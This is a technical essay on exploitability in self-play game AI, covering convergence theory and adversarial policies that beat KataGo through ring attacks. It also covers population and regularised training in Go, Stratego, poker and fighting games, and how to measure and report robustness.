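Some forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium, but the training behind programs such as KataGo differs from them in important ways. It may therefore leave weaknesses that an adversary could use, even though the program always faces an opponent of its own strength that is trying to win.

### Convergence in theory

In each round of fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player finds an exact best response to the average of the other's earlier policies and adds it to a collection. To play the average, a player picks one policy from their collection at random before the game and follows it to the end. Rudolph and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average approaches zero as the rounds continue.

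Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) relies on a quantity called regret. A player's regret after T games is how much more it would have earned in total by using the best single policy in hindsight. If the players used policies A₁ to A_T and B₁ to B_T, their regrets are

R₁ = max over A of Σ u(A, Bₜ) − Σ u(Aₜ, Bₜ)

R₂ = Σ u(Aₜ, Bₜ) − min over B of Σ u(Aₜ, B).

When the two are added, the payoffs from the games actually played cancel. Dividing by T then gives

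(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over A of u(A, B̄) − min over B of u(Ā, B),

where Ā and B̄ are the players' average policies. The right-hand side is the NashConv of those averages. CFR makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of games, so the NashConv falls towards zero.

Both guarantees apply to the average policy. The latest policy can remain highly exploitable throughout, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version is a best response to only the version before it. The versions then cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. In fictitious play, each new version is instead a best response to the average of all earlier versions. The example below breaks ties between equally good moves by choosing the one the previous version did not play.

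| Round | Latest-only training plays | Its exploitability | Fictitious play adds | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.17 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 | Rock | 4/9, 2/9, 3/9 | 0.11 |

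After n rounds, the average strategy has an exploitability of 1/n. But each version that fictitious play adds plays only a single move, so a developer who kept only the newest version would have a maximally exploitable agent.

Real training programs change the probabilities gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but this doesn't remove the problem. Rudolph and colleagues note that simple policy gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information.

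### Assumptions that deep self-play drops

The proof for fictitious play requires an exact best response in every round, but a neural network in self-play only takes small steps towards one. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that the network may never reach one, because training can stop at a policy that small changes do not improve, or because the network cannot represent the best response.

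Developers using deep self-play also usually skip the averaging and release the final network. Some teams average the network's parameters over training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) found that this consistently gave a stronger player than the latest parameters in Generals.io, an online strategy game. But the proofs apply to choosing at random between whole policies. Averaging two networks' parameters produces a third network, which may play unlike either of them.

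Finally, the proofs assume the method covers every position. A best response accounts for every position an opponent could bring about, and CFR minimises regret at every information set. A network in self-play learns mainly from the positions its own games reach. If it wrongly rates a move as bad, neither side plays the move, and the error goes uncorrected. KataGo rates the cyclic adversary's opening as very bad, so it is unlikely to try such an opening in self-play.

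Coverage is probably the most important of these assumptions in Go. In rock-paper-scissors and poker, a player has to randomise to avoid being exploited. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a program that judged every position correctly could always play the same move in a given position without becoming exploitable. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction between games with full and hidden information. KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary therefore come from misjudging positions rather than from playing too predictably.

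### Transitivity and skill

A game is transitive if, whenever policy A beats policy B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, self-play against only the latest version is enough, because a policy that beats the latest version also beats every earlier version.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy become nearly transitive at high levels of skill. They picture the policies in a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many policies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where there are many styles of play, and narrow near perfect play.

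Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Their proof uses a group of Go players who signal an identity number with their first moves, then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win. The designated loser throws the game. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through the whole group. By counting the ways to place stones on half of the board, they show that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. These players often lose on purpose, so the proof does not apply to strong play.

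Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments for the narrow upper part. They created about 1,000 agents for each of several games by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some agents that tried to lose. They then found an equilibrium among the agents, put the agents it used into a first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at intermediate skill and shrank towards the top. Their Go agents played on a three-by-three board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, with the most cycles at intermediate skill.

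If this picture is right, it would help explain why self-play has worked so well in Go. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that beating every member of a complete cluster guarantees progress to a higher one. A learner therefore needs a varied set of opponents while it is mediocre but fewer as it improves. Search and well-chosen network designs also help it start at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in.

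### The KataGo loop

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against this view. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle would be surprising if cycles were rare at KataGo's level.

The loop is hardest to reconcile with the simplest version of the model, in which policies fall into layers and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. A policy can then lose only to policies in its own layer or above. Each player in the loop beats the next, so its layer must be at least as high as the next player's. Because the loop returns to the first player, all four must be in the same layer. That layer would contain both KataGo and a program that loses to beginners, so it would span most of the range of what Go players call skill.

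Czarnecki and colleagues' clustering method is more flexible, but it produces a strange result here. Suppose we apply it to the adversary, KataGo, a professional and an amateur, counting only who usually wins and assuming that the professional also beats the adversary. The equilibrium uses the adversary, KataGo and the professional a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. These three form the top cluster, and the amateur falls in the one below despite beating the adversary.

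The loop therefore shows that a program far stronger than any human can still be too low on the spinning top to be safe from weak opponents. The top may still be narrow near perfect play. A perfect Go player that took each colour equally often would never lose more than half its games to anyone, so no loop like this one could include it. The hypothesis is consistent with the loop if height is measured as closeness to perfect play, but then we can't infer KataGo's height from its rating.

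The loop can also exist when results among ordinary players are mostly transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled general-purpose search programs and did not train agents to beat particular members of the sample, so they could easily have missed a policy like the adversary. They do warn, however, that reinforcement learning may find very weak policies that happen to beat a given opponent, and they cite exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

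### Explanations of the ring weakness

David Wu has suggested that the type of network is partly responsible. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group will survive by passing information along the group's stones. In a ring, the information could return to its starting point, so the network might count the same liberties twice. Wu suggests that the network has learned a local rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings.

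Tseng and colleagues put more weight on the narrowness of self-play. A program whose only opponent matches its strength and judges positions the same way has little reason to explore unusual ones. It can settle on a faulty rule because its opponent has the same fault and never exploits it.

These explanations are compatible, since training that rarely includes rings would not push a network to replace a local rule that usually works. Ring attacks also work on other Go programs, and Tseng and colleagues think a shared cause is more likely than a different one in each. A shared cause would fit either explanation, because the open-source programs combine convolutional networks with training modelled on AlphaZero, and the closed ones probably do too.

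Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the KataGo victims usually kept beating the earlier adversaries. This is some evidence against a simple cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which KataGo would forget old defences as it learned new ones and start losing to the early adversaries again. Tseng and colleagues attribute the victims' continued wins to training data that still included games from every previous round. But the victims did not generalise what they had learned about rings to new variations, even though a human would find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

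### The transformer experiment

To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every layer can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. Their training method was otherwise similar to KataGo's, and the network learned only from games it played against itself.

The strongest version had 16 layers and took 563 days of training on a V100 graphics processor. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, based on games against KataGo and players on the KGS server. It also won two of three games against professionals.

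They then trained Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary further against the transformer. The adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. If the adversary played each colour equally often, this gives a lower bound of 0.28 on the transformer's exploitability. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it tended to put small groups inside them and to fill most of the board. A human expert could also carry out the attack.

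Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo. The transformer also misevaluated rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The experiment rules out the theory that only convolutional networks have this weakness. Convolution could still make the weakness worse in KataGo, since two kinds of network can fail on the same positions for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem. Their network had less than a twentieth of the training KataGo's had by 2022, so it may not have trained long enough to learn a better rule.

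The result also does not prove that self-play is the cause. The transformer and KataGo were trained in a similar way, but both are also neural networks that learned from a limited set of examples. Telling these explanations apart would require a strong Go program that learned in a substantially different way, for example from a varied population of opponents.

### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested whether more varied opponents make an agent harder to exploit. They trained a main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting points, alternating updates between the main agent and the opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so the total number of training steps was n + 1 times that of the main agent alone. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

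One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. On average, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating victims trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating victims trained against 80 opponents.

This is evidence that the population-trained agents were harder to attack, but not that their exploitability was lower. Adversaries that trained for up to 50 million steps eventually outperformed them on average. Adversaries trained against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because training became unstable. By the end, the self-play agents were doing better against their adversaries than the population-trained agents were against theirs. The defence also took far more training than the attacks. With 80 opponents,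 the main agent and its population used about two billion steps, 40 times as many as the longest attack.

In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Czempin and Gleave initially found no successful adversary. They then let the players exchange messages that had no effect on the game. With at least 50 possible messages, adversaries learned to beat the self-play aggressor, and one playing as the defender earned almost twice the normal return.

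A perfect player could ignore the messages, so adding them does not change the value of the game. The adversary's extra success therefore came from the victim's learned responses to useless information. Training the aggressor against two opponents largely removed the weakness, and using up to 16 brought no clear further benefit. Adversaries given twice as much training as the victim still gained a little. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game has, which would explain why Laser Tag needed more than Simple Push.

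### Leagues and policy pools

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a more organised population called a league. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes its three kinds of agent. The main agent trains against past members of the league, playing the toughest ones more often. A main exploiter trains only to beat the latest main agent, then joins the pool of opponents so that the main agent can learn to correct the weaknesses it found. A league exploiter looks for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Main exploiters are effectively adversarial policies, so league training includes a search for exploits.

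*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for testing such methods on fighting games like Street Fighter. It concludes that, without human knowledge or demonstrations, it is still difficult to train an agent that is hard to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning*, which includes this work, gives the scores of new opponents trained with PPO, where a score of 1 would mean winning every game.

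| Victim's training method | Exploiter's score, left side | Exploiter's score, right side |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| League | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |

The league agent was almost as exploitable as an agent can be, and no less exploitable than the agent trained by independent PPO. In the same study, however, most agents trained on two-player games were harder to exploit than one trained only against the game's built-in characters. These results come from one implementation with far less computing power than AlphaStar had, so they do not show that a larger league would fail.

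Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the pool-based method that Rudolph and colleagues tested, follows the theory more closely. If every policy added to the pool were an exact best response, PSRO would eventually reach an equilibrium of the whole game, but it could take very many rounds. In their test, neither PSRO nor the other game-theoretic methods outperformed well-tuned policy gradient self-play.

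Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover ring attacks in Go automatically and train them away, but the computation required would be a serious obstacle. Training the first cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, so eight such responses would take more computation than KataGo itself did.

### Regularised self-play

Another approach changes the learning rule so that self-play settles down instead of cycling. Perolat and colleagues developed DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Its algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), penalises a player for moving away from a reference policy. If the players choose actions a and b with policies π and ρ, the first player's reward becomes

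r(a, b) − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(ρ(b) / ρ_ref(b)),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The second player's reward is the negative of this, so the game is still zero-sum. Learning in the modified game converges to a single pair of policies. R-NaD makes that pair the new reference and repeats the process, and the resulting sequence provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

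Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. The researchers set η to 0.2 and start with a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. Learning settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. The average exploitability of the two policies falls from 0.998 to 0.63, and a second step would reduce it to about 0.14.

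The proof applies to an idealised version of the algorithm. DeepNash itself uses a neural network, estimates the value of moves from sampled games, and changes the reference policy after a fixed number of steps, whether or not learning has settled. It also filters out unlikely moves afterwards. A related method, magnetic mirror descent, usually keeps a uniformly random reference policy. *NashDreamer* explains that players trained this way still choose some inferior moves after their policies converge, so their exploitability never reaches zero. Reducing the penalty during training might solve this, but *NashDreamer* reports no known proof that the method would then converge.

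Trained opponents have found weaknesses in at least one regularised agent. *Beyond Reasoning* trained its Liar's Poker agent, Solly, with R-NaD. In the small two-player version, the kind of game the proof covers, an opponent trained against Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands. It won an average of 0.12 ± 0.03 units per hand, which is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability if the seats were balanced. Expert humans won 52% of 100 hands, but that is too few hands to distinguish the result from a tie.

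Low exploitability is an assumption for the strongest regularised agents. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as robust against opponents that try to exploit it, but explain that estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. Their evidence comes from matches, including 42 wins in 50 games on the Gravon website.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that those matches were a weak test. Most top players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep using it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

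Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, gradually reduces both its penalty and the size of its updates. They found that reducing the penalty too quickly made the policy too predictable and often easy to exploit. They tested the finished program against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. He knew it would not adapt to him, had three weeks to play 20 games, and received a bonus for each win or draw. The table compares this match with other results for agents trained by self-play, counting draws as half a win.

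| Agent | Game | Opponents | Agent's wins, losses and draws | Opponents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Stratego | Players at the 2023 world championship | 19, 9, 0 | 32% |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 15% |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Players at the 2025 world championship | 38, 2, 0 | 5% |
| Ataraxos | Barrage (a shorter Stratego) | Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | 33% |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | The two strongest humans | 189, 67, 0 and 32, 18, 0 | 26% and 36% |

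All of these records give a lower bound of zero. Niemeijer's match is the best test of them because he was deliberately looking for weaknesses, but he played only 20 games, compared with the roughly one million that the cyclic adversary played in training.

One of Sokota and colleagues' experiments suggests how such a weakness could arise in Ataraxos. Before each move, the program searches by playing out possible continuations against a copy of its own network. Search normally raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the search result close to the network's original policy, the rating fell to 1,733. They explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

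## What a high or low figure says about an agent

An agent's exploitability and its match results measure different things, but each limits the other. Suppose that A and B play a long match, taking each seat half the time, and that e(A) and e(B) are their exploitabilities averaged over the two seats. B is one of the opponents that e(A) covers, so B cannot win more than e(A) per game on average. By the same reasoning, A cannot win more than e(B). Therefore

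−e(A) ≤ A's average winnings from B ≤ e(B).

If e(A) is close to zero, A cannot lose much to anyone. A large e(B) allows A to win a lot against B, but an ordinary opponent may win only a small fraction of the possible amount.

### Results against ordinary opponents

Timbers and colleagues matched two players in Leduc hold'em, the six-card toy game. One was a near-equilibrium policy from 1,000 iterations of CFR+, with an exploitability of about 0.00001. The other was a neural network trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game from the network in either seat. The network's NashConv, which sums over both seats, was 4.78, so a best response would win half that, or 2.39 per game. The near-equilibrium policy therefore won only 30% of what a best response would. In Liar's Dice, Timbers and colleagues put the share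 at 87%, so there is no fixed conversion between an agent's losses to a near-equilibrium policy and its exploitability.

The network's NashConv in Leduc was also slightly higher than the 4.74 of a player that moves at random. This difference reflects how each does against its own worst-case opponent and doesn't show which would win a match between them.

Among strong programs, the one that loses more to an adversary can still win head-to-head. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 poker competition, although local best response (LBR), in its best result against each, won more from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling conclude that results against LBR may not indicate how two programs will do against each other, and vice versa. Slumbot's margin over Act1 was less than 1% of what LBR won from either program. Neither program had trained to attack the other, so their match barely exposed the weaknesses that LBR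 exploited.

A high lower bound proves that at least one opponent can exploit the agent to that degree. Whether this matters in practice depends on which opponents the agent will face. A Go player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games may never see a ring attack, whereas opponents of a poker program that plays for money have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### Saturation

In Go, a strong program with one weakness may have the same exploitability as a program that resigns on its first move. A deterministic program always answers the same moves in the same way, and Go has no hidden information or chance, so an opponent that has beaten such a program once can win every time by repeating the same moves.

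When the program plays the colour that wins under perfect play, it therefore either beats every opponent or loses every game to its best response. When it plays the other colour, even a perfect player can lose every game, so losing adds nothing to its exploitability. Averaged over the two colours, its exploitability is either 0 or the maximum of 0.5, which is also the score of a program that always resigns.

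Timbers and colleagues make this argument about chess and conclude that exact exploitability would not be useful in large games of this kind, even if someone could compute it. A program that varies its moves can have an intermediate exploitability, but only if the variation sometimes leads away from its weakness. The problem is less severe in poker because players can lose many different amounts.

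Exploitability figures for fighting games are close to saturation. *Reinforcement Learning* rates Street Fighter agents on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss, then trains new PPO opponents against the highest-rated agent from each method. An exploiter that wins every game scores 1. The first figure in each pair is for the agent on the left side of the screen.

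| Victim's training method | Highest rating, left and right | Exploiter's score, left and right |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 and 1,503 | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| PSRO | 1,262 and 1,517 | 0.97 and 0.88 |
| Independent PPO | 1,082 and 1,164 | 0.96 and 0.91 |
| Two-timescale PPO (one side learns more slowly) | 1,080 and 919 | 0.96 and 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 and 1,150 | 1.00 and 0.95 |

On these ratings, the league agent on the left should win about 95% of its games against the independent PPO agent on the right, but the exploiters beat both more than 90% of the time. Human testers could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments. The exploiters' scores show that none of these agents is close to equilibrium, but they give almost no information about which agents play well.

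### The cost of finding an exploit

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard an agent is to exploit, for example by how much training the adversary needs. This would separate the two chess players, since anyone can beat the one that resigns. Early results in Go, from the 2020 version of their paper, fit the idea. Approximate best response (ABR) learned to beat AlphaZero at every search setting they tried, but took significantly longer when AlphaZero searched more.

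Their chess results in the same version were less encouraging. ABR learned to beat a version of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training updates, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. These later versions were not strong players, since AlphaZero could beat level 5 of Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, but no higher level. Judged by the effort needed to beat them, however, they would look very robust. Timbers and colleagues believe that the adversary, which started from a random network, never found a first win to learn from. The effort this attack required therefore depended on the adversary's starting point as well as the victim's play.

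Tseng and colleagues propose three criteria for a robust Go program:

- **Human robustness.** There is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person does not get the benefit of hindsight.
- **Training-compute robustness.** Training an adversary that beats the program takes a lot of computation, even with the best training method. The adversary may not use more computation per move than the program does.
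- **Inference-compute robustness.** The program's win rate against an adversary rises quickly as the program searches more.

Human robustness addresses saturation directly, because a Go program could have the maximum exploitability and still meet this standard if it lost only to lines too subtle for people to refute. KataGo does not meet it, nor do any of the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues tested. The researchers say that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time, for example by capturing the adversary's small group before it can help capture the ring. The word "intentionally" rules out defences that work by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which might happen to stop an attack, but they would lose this protection as they improved.

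Human robustness covers every opponent in some specified set, so one failure disproves it, but passing many tests cannot prove it. The standard is also easier to meet in games that people play badly.

Training-compute robustness has an exact definition. For a program π and a chosen p between 0 and 1, it is

min over training methods of the compute needed to produce an adversary that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games.

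Nobody can try every training method, so Tseng and colleagues note that in general they can only find upper bounds on this minimum. At p = 0.5, the minimum cannot exceed the compute used to train the program, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. The minimum is zero for an attacker who already has the program's weights.

The table shows the compute used for five of their attacks as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. The "total" column counts all training from a random network onward, and the last column counts only the training added to an earlier adversary or checkpoint. The ninth victim's compute includes the compute used to train the adversaries it learned to resist.

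| Victim and its visits | Adversary | Win rate | Total cost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 KataGo, 4,096 | Big | 75% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Ninth victim, 4,096 | Ninth | 59% | 26% | 3.6% |
| Ninth victim, 512 | Atari | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Ninth victim, 512 | Stall | 91% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Transformer, 65,536 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The transformer appears very robust when judged by total compute, because the attack used almost five times as much as the victim. But most of the attack's compute went into the original cyclic adversary, which Wang and colleagues had trained to beat KataGo. An attacker who already had that adversary would need only the rest.

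The known compute requirement of an attack also falls when someone finds a better method. Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth adversary could beat its victim in 90% of games, presumably with less search than in the table, using training compute equal to 26% of the victim's. The atari adversary, which started from a different checkpoint, won 81% of games against the same victim with 5%. A person who has studied the ring attack may need no training compute, as Kellin Pelrine showed by reproducing several attacks by hand.

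A better attack can only raise the lower bound on an agent's exploitability and lower the upper bound on the resources needed to exploit it. If an agent seems to take many resources to exploit, or its bound on exploitability is low, the reason may be a poor attack. The resources that known attacks require can still help someone judge how likely an attacker is to succeed soon, and distinguish between agents whose exploitability is close to the maximum.

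Inference-compute robustness also depends on the adversary. With eight times as much search, the ninth victim stopped nearly all of the atari adversary's wins, but even with over 2,000 times as much, the original KataGo still lost most games to the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing such trends with how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of their defended programs did well by this standard against the strongest adversaries.

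### Comparing two agents

Lower bounds alone don't show which of two agents is more exploitable. Suppose the largest possible exploitability is 0.5, and the best attacks found give lower bounds of 0.3 for agent A and 0.1 for agent B. A's exploitability is then between 0.3 and 0.5, and B's is between 0.1 and 0.5, so B could be the more exploitable.

Using the same attack on both agents makes the comparison fairer but can still rank their exploitability incorrectly. Lisý and Bowling argue that a program that does substantially better against LBR is probably closer to equilibrium. Yet LBR won far more from Act1 than from Slumbot when it could use 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, and the order reversed when it used them only in the last two rounds.

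A comparison is most informative when every victim faces the same attack algorithm with the same settings, access and budget, as *Reinforcement Learning* recommends for its fighting games. It also needs enough training runs to separate differences between victims from luck, and ideally the victims' ranking should hold under a second kind of attack. The result then supports a claim about how easy each agent is to exploit with those attacks and that budget.

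The budget must also be large enough for the attack to work. *NashDreamer* trains its adversaries with PPO for 3,000 updates, a tenth of the number used for the most heavily trained agent in the study. It marks a search as failed if the adversary earns less than the agent earns against itself, because a copy of the agent would have done better. No searches failed this check in the paper's main comparison. The check catches only serious failures, since an adversary that passes may still miss most of what a best response would win.

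*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) uses the same adversarial attack to compare four training methods in Footsies, a simple fighting game in which a single special attack ends the round. Two are versions of PPO that differ in how they reward random play. A third, EMAgnet, adds a penalty to PPO that keeps the policy close to one built from a running average of its past parameters. The fourth, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), plays a fifth of its games against saved versions of itself, favouring those it tends to lose to.

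McDonald and colleagues trained five agents with each method, for 25 million steps each. They then froze the agents and trained three PPO adversaries against each one with the same settings, for a total of 15 adversaries per method. Agents trained with different methods also played one another, with 2,400 games for each pair of methods.

PFSP beat every other method in these matches, and EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO. But the adversaries won most consistently against EMAgnet, which a ranking based on matches alone would not have shown.

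The evidence for ranking all the methods by exploitability is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, only EMAgnet and PFSP differed significantly from each other, with p-values of 0.048 for how often the adversary won and 0.045 for draws. This suggests that EMAgnet is easier than PFSP to exploit with this attack, but neither method differed significantly from either version of PPO. McDonald and colleagues also warn that they tuned the methods only roughly and that their figures are lower bounds.

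*EMAgnet* (2026), which all three researchers had helped write, found the reverse for the EMAgnet method in other games. It compared the method with two versions of PPO, using 24 random seeds and the same computing budget for each. EMAgnet produced less exploitable agents in games with many useless options, such as an added choice to forfeit. The study searched systematically for each method's best settings, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that the policy built from averaged parameters was often less exploitable than the latest one. These conflicting results are a reason not to treat exploitability in one game as a general property of a training method.

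A low figure in Footsies can also come from avoiding a fight. A round that runs out of time scores zero for both players, so an agent that never engages can turn losses into draws. All four methods produced agents that became more reactive as they trained and less likely to attack an opponent that stood still. McDonald and colleagues note that this behavior may make an agent less exploitable but would be undesirable in a computer opponent meant to entertain people.

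### More than two players, or shared interests

In games with more than two players, researchers usually measure how much one player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. If no player could gain, the policies are in equilibrium, but an equilibrium no longer guarantees each player a good result.

A policy can be part of an equilibrium without having the smallest possible worst-case loss. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them, and if all three match, nobody pays. If all three always show heads, they are in equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose 2 every game. But if the other two both switched to tails, the player who kept showing heads would lose 2 every game. Choosing at random would limit that player's average loss to 1 per game, whatever the others did.

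Solly, the Liar's Poker agent in *Beyond Reasoning*, also plays a three-player version of the game. A player receives 1 unit from each opponent for winning a bid and pays each opponent 1 unit for losing one. To test Solly, the researchers trained one adversary for each seat with a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action. Each adversary played against two frozen copies of Solly.

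The adversaries won about 1 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2, from a barely trained version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. The results were similar in all three seats. Three copies of Solly would average zero over the seats, so the adversaries' positive winnings mean that the copies are not in equilibrium.

The figure of 0.25 does not measure Solly's worst-case loss. The game is zero-sum, so the two copies lose 0.25 between them, or 0.125 each on average. Two opponents that both played against a single copy might win far more from it. Zero also may not be the right baseline, because perfect play may not guarantee a player zero against two opponents working together. *Beyond Reasoning* evaluates Solly mainly through games against expert humans.

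In games with thousands of agents, the gain from deviating has the same form. *Mean-Field Diffuser* defines exploitability as

max over π′ of J(π′, everyone else using π) − J(π, everyone else using π),

where J is one agent's expected total reward. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, the second term is zero and this is the ordinary exploitability. In general, it is what the agent currently earns, which may be far from anything it could guarantee.

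An agent can also gain by deviating without making any other agent worse off. In the Ising model, one of the study's three environments, agents sit on a grid and earn more when their choices match their neighbours'. An agent that gains by switching to match its neighbours raises their rewards too. In Gaussian Squeeze, another of the environments, all agents share a single reward, so any change that helps one helps all. "Exploitability" here measures whether agents have a reason to change their behaviour, so a low value does not mean the group is doing well.

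In the third environment, Battle, two teams fight each other. Here the study reports how much a whole team could gain by changing its policy while the other team's stayed fixed. This is closer to the two-player case, but the two teams' rewards do not sum to zero, because agents earn points for attacks and kills and lose a little with each step.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* takes the best of three learned responses, each trained on 50,000 simulated runs. Two use the reinforcement learning algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, and the third chooses the action that looks best one step ahead. The PPO and one-step responses each reached at least 94% of the REINFORCE response's value in Battle and 97% in the other environments. This agreement makes it less likely that one training run failed badly, but all three could have missed the same better response.

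The study divides the results by r_max·H/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward in one step, H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead and γ is the discount factor. Its own method scores below 0.05 in all three environments with 10,000 agents. But the most an agent could earn over H steps is at least H times smaller than this divisor, so in Battle, where H is 100, even a large gain over those steps would appear as a small number. The undivided gain would be easier to interpret.

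### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge what an adversary's results establish:

- **The victim.** This includes the exact version, its search visits and threads, the rules of the game and any optional settings. The stall adversary's attack as Black worked only with one of KataGo's settings turned on.
- **The adversary's access.** It may have seen only the victim's moves, or also its action probabilities or weights. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the adversary had more access.
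- **Compute.** Both the total and the added cost are useful, along with the compute used to train the victim and the number of games the adversary played in training.
- **Random seeds.** *NashDreamer* reports the best of ten adversaries, which gives the tightest bound, while McDonald and colleagues plot all 15 for each method, which also shows how reliably the attack works. Reporting both would be better, with new test games for the best adversary.
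- **Test games.** Readers need the number of games in each seat, the score for a draw, the game value if anyone knows it, and a confidence interval. Average winnings should appear in the game's own units as well as in any normalised form.
- **Failed attempts.** These include attacks that never beat the victim and changes that did not help. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that an adversary with hidden layers four times as large did no better against Solly, which makes it less likely that the size of the network was limiting the result.

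Failed attempts are especially easy to leave out of the published record. The 2020 version of Timbers and colleagues' paper shows three separate runs of their attack on AlphaZero in chess, with similar results each time. The 2022 version omits them, so its readers would not learn that the method had performed poorly against even a fairly weak chess agent.
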